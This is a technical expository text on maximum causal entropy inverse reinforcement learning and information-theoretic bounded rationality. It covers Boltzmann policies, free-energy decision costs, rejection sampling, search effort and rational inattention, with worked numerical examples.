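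$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_t(a_t|s_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\bar f,$$

with the action probabilities in each state summing to one.

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the feature constraint with a set of prices, θ, one for each feature:

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]-\theta\cdot\bar f.$$

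If θ is fixed for now, the last term is constant, and the observer can maximise the rest by working backwards. At the final decision, the observer needs the probabilities that maximise the average of θ·φ(s,a) plus their entropy. This is the single-choice problem with β = 1, so the solution is a Boltzmann policy, and the maximum, called the soft value of the state, is the logarithm of the policy's normaliser.

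One decision earlier, each action contributes θ·φ(s,a) immediately and the average soft value of the next state later. Adding the two gives a utility for each action, and the single-choice problem repeats. At every step,

$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

$$V_t(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_t(s,a),\qquad \pi_t(a|s)=\exp\big(Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)\big),$$

where s′ is the next state and the value after the last decision is zero. With an ordinary maximum in place of the log-sum-exp, this is value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy.

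To find θ, the observer lowers a feature's weight when the policy's average for that feature is above the observed average, and raises it when the policy's average is below. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the gap between these averages is the gradient of the dual problem, in which θ is chosen, so repeated small corrections lead to the solution. When the only feature is a known reward, θ is the rationality parameter β, and dividing Q and V by β expresses them in units of reward.

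The weights apply in every state, including those the demonstrator never visited, so the policy predicts that a driver who avoids left turns in one district will avoid them in the next. The recursion makes all actions equally likely in an unvisited state only if they have equal soft values there. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggests instead that all actions should be equally likely in such states.

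Heim also gives an example of how predictions suffer when the policy doesn't depend on history. Ships from the east and west pass through the same channel on the way to a port, and then those from the east always turn northeast and those from the west always turn northwest. If the two groups are equally large, a policy based only on the current position gives each turn a probability of one half. To predict better, the observer must include the ship's origin in the state.

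### A two-step example

Suppose an agent first goes left or right. Going left leads to the running example's choice among actions worth 3, 2 and 0. Going right leads to a gamble that gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, with no further choice. An agent that maximises expected reward goes right, because the gamble is worth 3.2 on average and the best action on the left is worth 3.

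At β = 1, the soft value of the state on the left is log(e³ + e² + 1) = 3.349. The gamble's value is its mean, 3.2, since the recursion averages over chance events and takes the log-sum-exp only over choices. The probability of going left is therefore

$$\frac{e^{3.349}}{e^{3.349}+e^{3.2}}=\frac{28.47}{28.47+24.53}=0.537.$$

After going left, the agent takes the three actions with the usual probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Overall, its mean reward is 2.897 and its causal entropy is 1.074. These add up to 3.970, the soft value of the starting state. An observer who knew only that the mean reward was 2.897 would get β = 1 and this policy.

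The causal-entropy policy favours going left even though the best plan is to go right. Going left leads to a later choice among three actions, and the uncertainty about that choice counts towards the soft value of going left. The 2008 approximation favours going right because it overweights the gamble's lucky outcome. It gives the gamble a weight of 0.8e⁴ + 0.2 = 43.88, which makes the probability of going right 0.606.

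### Is the problem convex?

In a convex maximisation problem, every point between two permitted solutions is also permitted, and any local optimum is a global one. Ziebart and colleagues describe the maximum-causal-entropy problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it is "not convex in general". Both are right because they write the problem in different variables.

Gleave and Toyer use the action probabilities in each state as their variables. In the two-step example, the probability of going left and then taking the best action is a product of two of these variables. Suppose the observer knows that the demonstrator does this 25% of the time. One policy that matches this figure always goes left and then takes the best action 25% of the time. Another goes left 25% of the time and then always takes the best action. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives 62.5% for each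 step, so the averaged policy goes left and then takes the best action about 39% of the time (62.5% × 62.5%), which does not match the observed 25%.

Ziebart and colleagues use the causally conditioned probabilities of whole action sequences as their variables. The probability of going left and then taking the best action is now a single variable, equal to 25% in both policies and in their average. The feature constraints are linear in these variables, as are the constraints that prevent future states from influencing earlier actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) gets a convex problem in a similar way for very large populations of interacting agents, using the long-run frequency of each state-action pair as the variables.

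Convexity alone does not guarantee that finite weights exist. The 2010 proof also requires that some policy can achieve the feature averages and that the solution has full support, meaning it gives every action a positive probability. In the two-step example, a mean reward of 3.2 rules out full support, because only an agent that always goes right achieves it. No finite β gives that mean, though the mean approaches 3.2 as β grows. The same happens whenever a demonstrator is optimal for some weighting of the features, unless every policy is equally good under that weighting. Ziebart and colleagues suggest requiring the averages to match only within a small margin, which keeps the weights finite.

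### The guarantee for forecasts

The game between a forecaster and an opponent that justified maximum entropy for a single choice also works for sequences. The forecaster now predicts each action after seeing the current state and everything before it. Ziebart and colleagues state that the maximum-causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case total log loss. (Their printed formula omits the minus sign. Chen and Ziebart (2013), in *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, include it in their version, which predicts an unknown system under a known policy.)

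The recursion gives a short proof. The loss from one action is

$$-\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)=V_t(s_t)-\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t].$$

When we add up these losses over the sequence, the expected soft value of the next state at each step cancels against the soft value at the following step. The expected total is therefore the starting soft value minus θ·f̄, which is the same for every demonstrator with average features f̄. As in the single-choice game, no other forecast can guarantee a lower expected loss.

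This argument does not require the demonstrator to randomise. Suppose the demonstrator in the two-step example always goes left and takes the action worth 3. An observer who knows only that its mean reward is 3 calculates a β of about 1.47 and assigns the demonstrator's actual behaviour a probability of 0.387, which is a loss of 0.949 nats. A different demonstrator, which goes right 93.75% of the time and otherwise goes left and takes the worst action, also has a mean reward of 3 and gives the observer the same expected loss. The guarantee holds for both, although neither follows a Boltzmann policy and the first is completely predictable to anyone who has watched it long enough.

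The guarantee depends on the observer having the correct transition probabilities and feature averages. The cancellation requires the real transition probabilities to match those in the recursion. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends the result to cases where the observer knows only that these probabilities lie within a given set. As for the feature averages, if the mean reward were really 2.9 instead of 3, the expected loss would rise by 0.147, which is β times the error. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (2018) shows that using the Brier score instead of log loss again leads to a different entropy.

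### Tests of the method

The 2010 paper reports three experiments, all with simulated demonstrators. In the first, the researchers tried to learn how to keep a model helicopter hovering. They generated five 100-step trajectories by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They then learned a cost function from the trajectories, found the best controller for it, and measured its performance under the true cost.

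Maximum-margin planning did poorly because no cost function makes the noisy trajectories optimal. The controller from the causal-entropy method did better than the demonstrations, and it is guaranteed to do at least as well when the cost is quadratic and the averages match. The setting also favoured the method. For a linear system with quadratic costs, the maximum-causal-entropy policy is the optimal controller plus Gaussian noise, and the researchers produced the data in much the same way.

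The second experiment is more informative, because the demonstrators were not Boltzmann agents. Three agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, and each agent had a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. At each step the agent drew a planning horizon at random and took the best action for it. In each of six settings, the researchers trained the models on five 40-step sequences and tested them on one. The causal-entropy model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the trajectory model, which treats agents as able to make lucky outcomes more likely at a penalty. This is good evidence for counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices when outcomes are also random, though both models assume exponential weights.

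In the third experiment, a simulated mechanic tested and replaced parts of a car that would not start. Each action had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration. The mechanic added Gaussian noise to the value of each action and took the one with the highest total. The causal-entropy model predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on the frequencies of past actions, even with a tenth of the training data. Its error rate quickly fell to the minimum that the mechanic's randomness allowed. Gaussian noise does not produce exactly Boltzmann choices, so the result shows that the model can predict well when its form is slightly wrong.

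Related models have been tested on human behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, report that adding traffic and time of day to the taxi model raised the share of the route it predicted to 82.6%, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route. They also modelled how 12,248 Americans spent a day. Their model needed 118.3 bits on average to record a person's activities, against 122.6 for a simple model in which each activity depends only on the one before. The difference is small, and their model also used the person's age and gender and the time of day.

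### From a forecast to a model of the agent

In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues say the utilities should be interpreted as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions", meaning numbers that raise or lower the forecast probabilities. In his doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) likewise recommends matching what is purposeful in the behaviour and otherwise remaining as uncertain as possible. A 2013 journal article, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, presents the principle as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one.

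Gleave and Toyer describe this method as modelling a demonstrator who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus "that rewards randomising between actions". With θ fixed, the Lagrangian is exactly that objective. But in the derivation, the entropy measures the observer's uncertainty, and the weights are Lagrange multipliers on the observer's constraints. An agent that maximised the Lagrangian would behave as the forecast predicts, but many other agents might too.

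The second description became more natural as researchers began to replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network fitted by maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer as feature matching for a weighted sum, but Gleave and Toyer note that the original feature-matching justification no longer applies to a neural network, although the method still seems to work well. That leaves only the likelihood, which is naturally read as a claim about how the demonstrator chooses.

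Researchers still use both readings. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces the exponential formula as the probability that an agent chooses a trajectory. Alkır and colleagues instead assume that each expert maximises its average reward with no entropy term, and use causal entropy only to select among the policies that match.

Behaviour can look partly random for several reasons. Ziebart and colleagues' paper on human behaviour lists information that the agent has and the observer lacks, randomness in how the agent decides, and randomness in the outcomes. An agent that looks random only because the observer lacks its information may never randomise. Gleave and Toyer write that the entropy bonus lets the method treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, but an agent that makes random mistakes would plan differently from one that values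 randomness.

The two-step example can distinguish them. The table compares four agents that, after going left, all choose among 3, 2 and 0 with the same Boltzmann probabilities. They value going left differently, and each uses its own value to make the first choice with β = 1.

| Why the agent's later choice is random | Value of going left | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|
| It gets a bonus for entropy | 3.349 | 0.463 |
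| It makes mistakes but does not expect to | 3 | 0.550 |
| It makes mistakes and expects to | 2.635 | 0.638 |
| It pays for departing from equal probabilities | 2.250 | 0.721 |

An observer who saw only the choices on the left could not tell these agents apart. Only the first is the agent that Gleave and Toyer describe. The last row also gives a reason to be careful with costs of precision. For a single choice, a bonus for entropy and a cost of departing from equal probabilities give the same policy, but in a sequence they can differ, because the bonus makes a state with more actions more attractive and the cost does not.

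So to justify the agent reading, one would need evidence that the demonstrator values entropy itself, or an argument that its situation makes randomising worthwhile. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, look for such an argument. They note that the axioms of utility theory support maximising expected reward but not adding entropy to it, and then prove that the entropy objective solves two other problems.

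In one, the agent does not know which trajectory will succeed and keeps trying until it finds the right one. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar otherwise. If the agent must use the same policy on every attempt, it does best by choosing each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the cookie is there. It then looks left two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. An agent that always looks left may never find the cookie. But an agent that remembers its failures would look left first and then right, which takes only 1.2 attempts on average, so randomising is optimal here only for an agent that cannot adjust after failing. In the equivalent entropy problem, the "reward" for each jar is half the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the cookie being there. An observer who interpreted this reward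 as a preference between jars would be wrong, because the agent wants only the cookie.

In the other problem, an adversary chooses the reward function after seeing the policy, and randomising helps for the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) shows that when an adversary can change the environment's dynamics, the entropy objective gives a lower bound on the agent's worst-case reward, but the objective uses a different reward function from the one the agent wants to protect. So even if an agent has good reason to follow a maximum-causal-entropy policy, the rewards inferred using the formula may not be the agent's own.

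## The free-energy model: choice as a costly change from a prior policy

An agent has good reason to follow a Boltzmann policy if precise choices have a cost of the right form. Between 2010 and 2013, Ortega and Braun tried to derive that form from a few assumptions. In their model, the agent starts with a reference policy p₀, called the prior, which describes how it would act without deliberating. Deliberation changes p₀ into a new policy p. This change has a cost, so the agent has to weigh better choices against the cost of reaching them.

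### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, first stated the assumptions in terms of utilities. Their thermodynamics paper restates them in terms of costs, which are easier to follow. Suppose deliberation narrows an agent's options from one set to a smaller set inside it, and let r be the probability that the agent would have ended up in the smaller set anyway. The assumptions are:

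1. The cost depends only on r.
2. Narrowing the options in two steps costs the same in total as narrowing them in one.
3. The cost rises as r falls.

The cost of narrowing the options to a fraction r of them is f(r). Narrowing them to a half, and then to a third of that half, leaves a sixth, so f(1/6) must equal f(1/2) + f(1/3). In general f(rs) = f(r) + f(s), and given the third assumption, f must therefore be logarithmic.

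To see why, choose units so that f(1/2) = 1. Then f(1/4) = 2, f(1/8) = 3 and so on. Narrowing the options to a third ten times over leaves one part in 59,049, which is between 2⁻¹⁶ and 2⁻¹⁵. By the third assumption, 10f(1/3) lies between 15 and 16, so f(1/3) is between 1.5 and 1.6. More repetitions tighten the range around log₂ 3, which is about 1.585. The same argument works for any r, and in general units

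$$f(r)=-\frac1\beta\log r,$$

where 1/β is the price of one nat.

The first assumption is the strongest. It implies that finding its keys and proving a theorem have the same cost for an agent if it had the same chance of doing either without deliberating. The second assumption rules out a fixed cost for each step and any reduction in cost from reordering the steps.

### From the cost to the policy

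Reaching action a directly from the prior p₀ costs −(1/β) log p₀(a). Once deliberation has changed the policy to p, reaching a costs −(1/β) log p(a). Costs are additive, so the cost of deliberation is the difference, (1/β) log(p(a)/p₀(a)).

In the running example, with utilities of 3, 2 and 0, a uniform prior and β = 1, this difference is 0.750 for the best action, −0.250 for the middle one and −2.250 for the worst. The negative numbers mean that deliberation made those actions harder to reach. Averaged over the final policy, the difference is 0.385, which is the relative entropy D(p‖p₀). (At this point Ortega and Braun identify the cost with (1/β) log p, which has the opposite sign from their own theorem.)

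Subtracting the average cost from expected utility gives the free energy, so the agent's best policy is again the one proportional to p₀(a) exp(βU(a)). The maximum free energy is

$$F^*=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a p_0(a)\exp(\beta U(a)),$$

which is what the decision problem is worth to the agent after it has paid for deliberation. In the running example this is 2.635 − 0.385 = 2.250.

As β approaches zero, the penalty for deliberation outweighs any gain from it, so the agent keeps its prior, which gives a value of 1.667 in the example. As β grows without limit, the agent takes the best action that its prior allows, and the value approaches 3. If several actions tie for best, it chooses among them in proportion to their prior probabilities. When β is very negative, the agent takes the worst action, and Ortega and Braun use negative β to represent opponents.

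The axioms establish less than they seem to. Ortega and Braun define an action's utility as the reduction in its cost when the policy changes, so U(a) equals (1/β) log(p(a)/p₀(a)) plus a constant, and any policy is again optimal for some utility function. Even if U is specified independently, the axioms determine only the form of the cost, not whether agents incur it.

The logarithm also rules out any action to which the prior gives zero probability, because a policy that uses the action has infinite relative entropy to the prior. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) proposes replacing relative entropy with Wasserstein distance, which stays finite because it depends on how far probability has to move between actions.

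### The molecule in a box

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, support the logarithm with an argument from physics. Imagine a box containing a single gas molecule, surrounded by a heat bath at temperature T. At first the molecule could be anywhere in the box. A piston then pushes it into a fraction r of the volume, which takes work of

$$W=-kT\log r,$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Narrowing down where the molecule is therefore costs kT per nat. This agrees with Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT log 2 of heat. Every agent is a physical system, so any change in its information requires some physical change, and Ortega and Braun conclude that it has a price in energy.

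The minimum energy required is tiny. At body temperature, kT is about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the 0.385 nats in the running example require at least 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 10²² times that minimum in one second, although it also does many other things in that time. A modern AI chip uses roughly a picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) for one arithmetic operation, which is more than a hundred million times kT.

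If deciding used only the physical minimum of energy, animals would hardly ever make mistakes. Suppose an animal chooses between two foods that differ by one calorie, or 4.2 joules, and values them by their energy. With 1/β equal to kT, β times the difference is about 10²¹, so the animal would never take the worse food. The minimum also assumes that the piston moves very slowly, so it poorly describes an agent that must decide quickly.

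Ortega and Braun allow for this by giving each device its own conversion factor between nats and energy. They extend the formula to a coin, a door and a train, each of which takes more energy per nat than the molecule. But a larger factor does not make the energy needed logarithmic in the prior probability. Suppose a door is already closed with probability r, and closing it takes one push if it is open. The expected number of pushes needed to make sure it is closed is 1 − r. When r falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1 − r rises by half, while −log r doubles. As r approaches zero, −log r grows without limit, but closing the door never takes more than one push.

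So the thermodynamic argument gives the actual work required for the molecule and a lower limit for everything else. It is only an analogy for the resources brains and computers use to make decisions, and its conversion factor is another name for the unknown β.

### Producing the policy by rejection sampling

Search effort is a more plausible source of the cost. Ortega and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that produces the free-energy policy exactly. The agent first sets a target U*, which must be at least as high as the best utility available. It then repeats these steps:

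1. Draw an action a from the prior.
2. Accept it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)).
3. If it is rejected, start again.

On each attempt, the probability of drawing and accepting a is p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) times the constant exp(−βU*). The accepted actions therefore follow the Boltzmann policy exactly, and the agent never has to calculate a normaliser or an entropy.

In the running example with U* = 3, the agent accepts the best action every time it is proposed, the middle one 36.8% of the time and the worst one 5.0% of the time. With a uniform prior, it accepts 47.3% of proposals, so it needs 2.12 proposals on average to choose an action.

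The number of proposals depends on how common good actions are under the prior, and splitting every action into many equivalent ones does not change this number. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million options, whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. For utilities like these, an agent with β = 50 inspects only about 100 options, which it can do in parallel, and gets an average utility of about 0.98.

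But the agent needs to know roughly how good the best action is before finding it. In the running example, a cautious target of 4 leaves the policy unchanged but raises the average number of proposals to 5.75. A target that is too low changes the policy. With a target of 2, the agent is closer to Simon's satisficer than to a Boltzmann agent, because it accepts the best and middle actions whenever they are proposed. It then takes the three actions with probabilities of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063.

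### Does relative entropy measure search effort?

If relative entropy measured the logarithm of the number of proposals, the agent in the running example would need exp(0.385), or 1.47, instead of 2.12. The formula for the average number of proposals N explains the gap. With U* equal to the best utility, the overall acceptance rate is exp(β(F* − max U)), so

$$\log \mathbb{E}[N]=\beta(\max U-F^*)=D(p\,\|\,p_0)+\beta\Big(\max U-\sum_a p(a)U(a)\Big).$$

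The gap is therefore β times the average utility the agent gives up. In the example, the gap is 0.365, and adding 0.385 gives log 2.12 = 0.750.

This 0.750 is also the value of log(p(a)/p₀(a)) for the best action. Relative entropy averages this quantity over all the actions, while the number of proposals depends on its maximum, which information theorists call the Rényi ∞-divergence. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove that no method can use fewer draws on average if it examines draws from p₀ one at a time and decides when to stop based on those seen so far. Such a method cannot select action a more often than a comes up among its draws, so p(a) is at most p₀(a) times the average number of draws. The average is therefore at least p(a)/p₀(a) for every action, and this ratio is 2.12 for the best action in the example.

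The gap between the average number of proposals and the exponential of the relative entropy can be very large. Suppose one action in a million is good, the others are equally bad, and the agent's policy takes the good one 10% of the time. With a uniform prior, the relative entropy is only 1.06 nats, and its exponential is 2.9, but the agent needs 100,000 proposals on average. Tossing a coin first and searching only 10% of the time doesn't help, because each search then takes a million proposals on average. The gap is much smaller for the million options in Ortega and colleagues' simulation. At β = 50, it is about 1 nat on a log scale, so the number of proposals is a little under three times the exponential of the relative entropy.

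Ortega and colleagues recognize that the relative entropy is only part of the search cost. They define the difficulty of a decision as (1/β) log E[N], split it into the two terms above, and treat the second term as a loss of utility. This is mathematically consistent, but it makes utility itself a measure of search difficulty. If utility is instead something like money or food, and each proposal uses some of it up, the free energy is the wrong objective.

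The Boltzmann policy then doesn't make the best use of the agent's proposals. Suppose the agent in the running example stops accepting the worst action and accepts the middle one 41.8% of the time instead of 36.8%. It still needs 2.12 proposals on average, but it now takes the three actions with probabilities of 0.705, 0.295 and 0, and its mean utility rises from 2.635 to 2.705. Its relative entropy to the prior also rises, from 0.385 to 0.492 nats, even though it needs no more proposals. So an agent can use the algorithm to follow a Boltzmann policy without difficult calculations, but the algorithm doesn't explain why an agent penalized for each proposal would do so.

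Relative entropy is a good measure of the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a random list of draws from p₀. The sender picks an entry so that the chosen action follows the policy p, and transmits that entry's position in the list. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (Flamich, 2025) develops this technique for compressing images and other data. *Faster Relative Entropy Coding with Greedy Rejection Coding* (Flamich, Markou and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) describes an algorithm whose average message is only slightly longer than the relative entropy, although its running time grows exponentially with the Rényi ∞-divergence. In the million-action example, the average message is short because the sender can use almost any entry 90% of the time.

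Recent work on compression shows that a short message can take a very long time to encode. Flamich writes that most of the basic algorithms would take thousands of years to encode a thumbnail-sized image, and proves that no general-purpose algorithm of this kind avoids the problem. *Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (2026) discusses an earlier code that sorts the proposals to keep messages short. That code needs at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 9 bits, where I is the relative entropy in bits, averaged over the situations the sender might face. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (2026) gives an example in which the average message has almost the ideal length but the expected running time is infinite.

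An agent can search much faster when its options lie along a line and the ratio of p to p₀ has a single peak. Markou (2022) studies this case in *Notes on the runtime of A\*, sampling*. The running time is then proportional to the Rényi ∞-divergence instead of its exponential. If the ratio peaks at 100,000, the search takes some multiple of 11.5 steps instead of 100,000. Search effort therefore depends on the algorithm and the arrangement of the options, neither of which appears in the free energy.

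### How far the agent falls short of the best action

Economists have a simpler model of bounded rationality, called ε-optimality, in which an agent accepts any action whose utility is within ε of the best. Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, connect it to the free-energy model by proving that the agent's mean utility is within

$$\varepsilon=-\frac1\beta\log p_0(a_{\max})$$

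of the best, where a_max is the best action. With a uniform prior over M actions, ε is (log M)/β.

The proof combines two inequalities. Mean utility is at least F*, because relative entropy is never negative. F* is at least max U + (1/β) log p₀(a_max), because the sum inside F* is at least as large as its term for the best action.

The bound is loose in the running example, where it allows a shortfall of 1.099 and the actual shortfall is 0.365. For utilities at least one unit apart, Braun and Ortega prove another bound, exp(−β) times the range of the utilities, which is tighter when β is large. At β = 5, the first bound is 0.220, the second is 0.020, and the actual shortfall is 0.007.

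Braun and Ortega write that when β is at least (log M)/ε, any decision the agent takes is within ε of the optimum, but the proof bounds only the average shortfall. In the running example, ε = 0.5 requires β of about 2.2. At that value the mean shortfall is only 0.104, but the agent still takes an action at least one unit worse than the best about 10% of the time, which an ε-optimal agent would never do. Jeon and colleagues' treatment of satisficing likewise limits the average but not each choice.

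The free-energy policy does have one advantage over always choosing the best action, which is that it still works if an opponent removes some actions after the agent has fixed its policy. The agent rescales its remaining probabilities, and by IIA the result is the Boltzmann policy for the actions that are left, so the bound still holds for them. A policy that puts all its probability on one action fails if the opponent removes that action, because there is no probability left to rescale.

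### Other prices for reducing uncertainty

Gottwald and Braun (2019) start from weaker assumptions in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*. They break deliberation into elementary computations that each move a little probability from a less likely action to a more likely one. One policy is less uncertain than another if the agent can reach it from the other in a finite number of these steps, where the agent may also relabel the actions.

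This does not rank every pair of policies. For example, neither (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) nor (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) is less uncertain than the other, because the first has the larger top probability (1/2 versus 2/5) but the second has the larger total for its top two (4/5 versus 3/4).

Gottwald and Braun handle a non-uniform prior by splitting the actions into pieces that are all equally likely under the prior. If the prior is (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), the three actions are split into one, three and two pieces. Deliberation then makes the probabilities of the six pieces less equal.

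Any function that increases with every elementary computation can serve as the cost. Relative entropy and the sum of squared probabilities both meet this condition, but the sum of squared probabilities does not lead to a Boltzmann policy.

Deriving the exponential requires an extra condition, additivity under coarse-graining. Suppose an agent first chooses a group of actions and then an action within the group. Additivity requires the cost of the first stage plus the cost of the second, averaged over the groups, to equal the cost of choosing the action in a single step. Gottwald and Braun prove that only multiples of relative entropy satisfy this condition. Ortega and Braun's second axiom is much the same, so the logarithm has the same source in both derivations.

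When an agent chooses one of four equally likely actions, relative entropy gives the same cost whether the choice takes one stage (log 4) or two (log 2 + log 2). The squared cost, rescaled to n∑pᵢ² − 1 for n actions, is 3 in one stage but 1 + 1 = 2 in two, so the condition excludes it.

Gottwald and Braun state that for a large class of costs, including the squared cost, deciding in stages never costs more than deciding at once. They suggest that relative entropy might therefore be the cost that no cleverer strategy can reduce. But for some policies, deciding in stages does increase the squared cost. Suppose deliberation changes four equal probabilities to 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% and 0%, with the first two actions in one group and the last two in the other. The squared cost is 0.375 for a single decision, but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for choosing a group and then an action within it.

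Real search often violates additivity. Gottwald and Braun point out that looking through a list one item at a time takes longer than repeatedly halving a sorted list. Finding one of 1,024 names takes about 500 looks on average with the first method and about 10 with the second, although both remove the same uncertainty. Additivity in nats describes the second method, in which every look halves the options, and there is no reason to expect it of an agent that cannot sort its options.

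They also show that raising β always makes the Boltzmann policy less uncertain relative to the prior, so an agent with a higher β has done more work under every admissible cost. The best policy for a given amount of work still depends on which cost is used. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) replaces relative entropy in the free energy with other divergences, and the agent's policy then moves away from the prior along a different path. Experiments may favour one of these alternatives, since *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) reports that people respond less to incentives than the standard information cost predicts.

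### Where does the prior come from?

p₀ is given in the model. Ortega and Braun describe it as the agent's initial default policy, which could be a habit. Ortega and colleagues treat it as knowledge the agent has in the form of samples, so that good actions come to mind more often than bad ones.

An observer who can choose any prior can explain any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability. Suppose an agent takes actions worth 3, 2 and 0 equally often. It might have a uniform prior and β = 0, or it might have β = 1 and a prior habit of taking the worst action 84% of the time, which deliberation only partly corrects. To test the model, a researcher needs separate evidence about the prior, such as the agent's choices when it has no time to think or when the rewards are equal.

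If the agent must use one prior for many situations, the prior that gives the highest free energy is its average policy over those situations, as in models of rational inattention. Gottwald and Braun note that an agent can calculate this average only if it knows how often each situation arises. Otherwise it has to learn the prior from experience, and the free energy for a single decision does not include the resources that learning requires.

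### What does it cost to weigh the cost?

An agent that subtracts the cost of deliberation from utility has a new optimisation problem, which also takes effort to solve. Accounting for that effort would create a third problem, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues add that each problem is usually harder than the one before.

Their answer is the interrupted agent described earlier, which maximises utility until its resources run out and never solves the combined problem. An agent can follow the free-energy policy without solving that problem by using rejection sampling, which needs only a source of proposals, a target and a way to evaluate each proposal.

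But interruption alone is not enough to derive a Boltzmann policy; one also has to assume a particular method of search. Suppose the agent in the running example has time to inspect two different actions at random, and keeps the better one. It takes the best action two thirds of the time, the middle one a third of the time and the worst one never. Its mean utility is 2.667 after two inspections, while the rejection sampler gets 2.635 after an average of 2.12 inspections. In a very large set of options, an agent gains little from avoiding repeats, but it can still gain from remembering the best option so far.

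The algorithm also assumes that the agent can evaluate each proposal at a small, constant cost. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, shows how badly this can fail. In Liu's model, the agent sees a signal, knows the process that generated it, and has to choose the best action given what the signal implies. A regulator who reads a drug's safety result and knows how the trial worked is in this position. Unless one action is best in every state of the world, no algorithm can always find the best action in a time that grows only polynomially with the description of the process and the signal. (The proof assumes that P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture in complexity theory.)

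This holds even if there are only two signals. Liu builds the process around a logical formula, so that the best action reveals whether the formula is true for more than half of its inputs, which is a very hard counting problem. With two signals, and a prior equal to the agent's average policy, the information cost is at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however long the calculation takes.

Liu's result is about an agent that must choose correctly after every signal. An agent that only has to be nearly optimal on average can use an efficient sampling method if the number of possible signals is small. If the agent ends up with the same policy in both tasks, the information cost is no higher for the hard task than for the easy one.

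*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) points out that resolving an unlikely tie between options may reveal a lot of information but barely improve the decision. The paper therefore values a computation by how much it improves the final choice. An agent that allocated its effort this way would ignore the tie, whereas a penalty per nat depends only on how far the policy moves from the prior.

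## Limits on information rate: rational inattention and compressed policies

The free-energy model takes the prior p₀ as given. In rational inattention, a related theory from economics, the agent's optimisation determines the prior. The agent is unsure what its actions are worth and can learn more, at a cost, before choosing. Its choices look random because it stops before learning everything.

The cost depends on mutual information. Suppose the agent initially gives each state s of the world a probability μ(s), and takes action a with probability p(a|s) when the state is s. Its average policy is w(a) = ∑ₛ μ(s)p(a|s), and the mutual information between state and action is

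$$I=\sum_s\mu(s)\sum_a p(a|s)\log\frac{p(a|s)}{w(a)}.$$

The mutual information between state and action is the relative entropy from the average policy to the policy in each state, averaged over the states. It measures how much the action reveals about the state. It is zero for an agent that behaves the same way in every state, whether the agent always takes one action or always tosses a coin. A penalty on mutual information therefore penalizes an agent for responding to the state, but not for choosing its actions precisely.

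### How much information does a decision need?

Claude Shannon studied this kind of trade-off in 1959. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) describes his question as how quickly a message can pass through a limited channel, such as a telegraph wire, if some average distortion is acceptable. The rate-distortion function gives the least mutual information that keeps the average distortion within a chosen limit.

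For a decision, the distortion is the payoff the agent gives up. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the agent has to pick the action that matches the state.

| Accuracy | Least information (nats) | Extra nats per unit of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 1.10 |
| 88.1% | 0.328 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 2.94 |
| 100% | 0.693 | no limit |

An agent that gains 1 for a match and loses 1/β for each nat it learns should keep learning until the last column reaches β. If it loses 0.5 per nat, then β = 2 and it stops at 88.1% accuracy.

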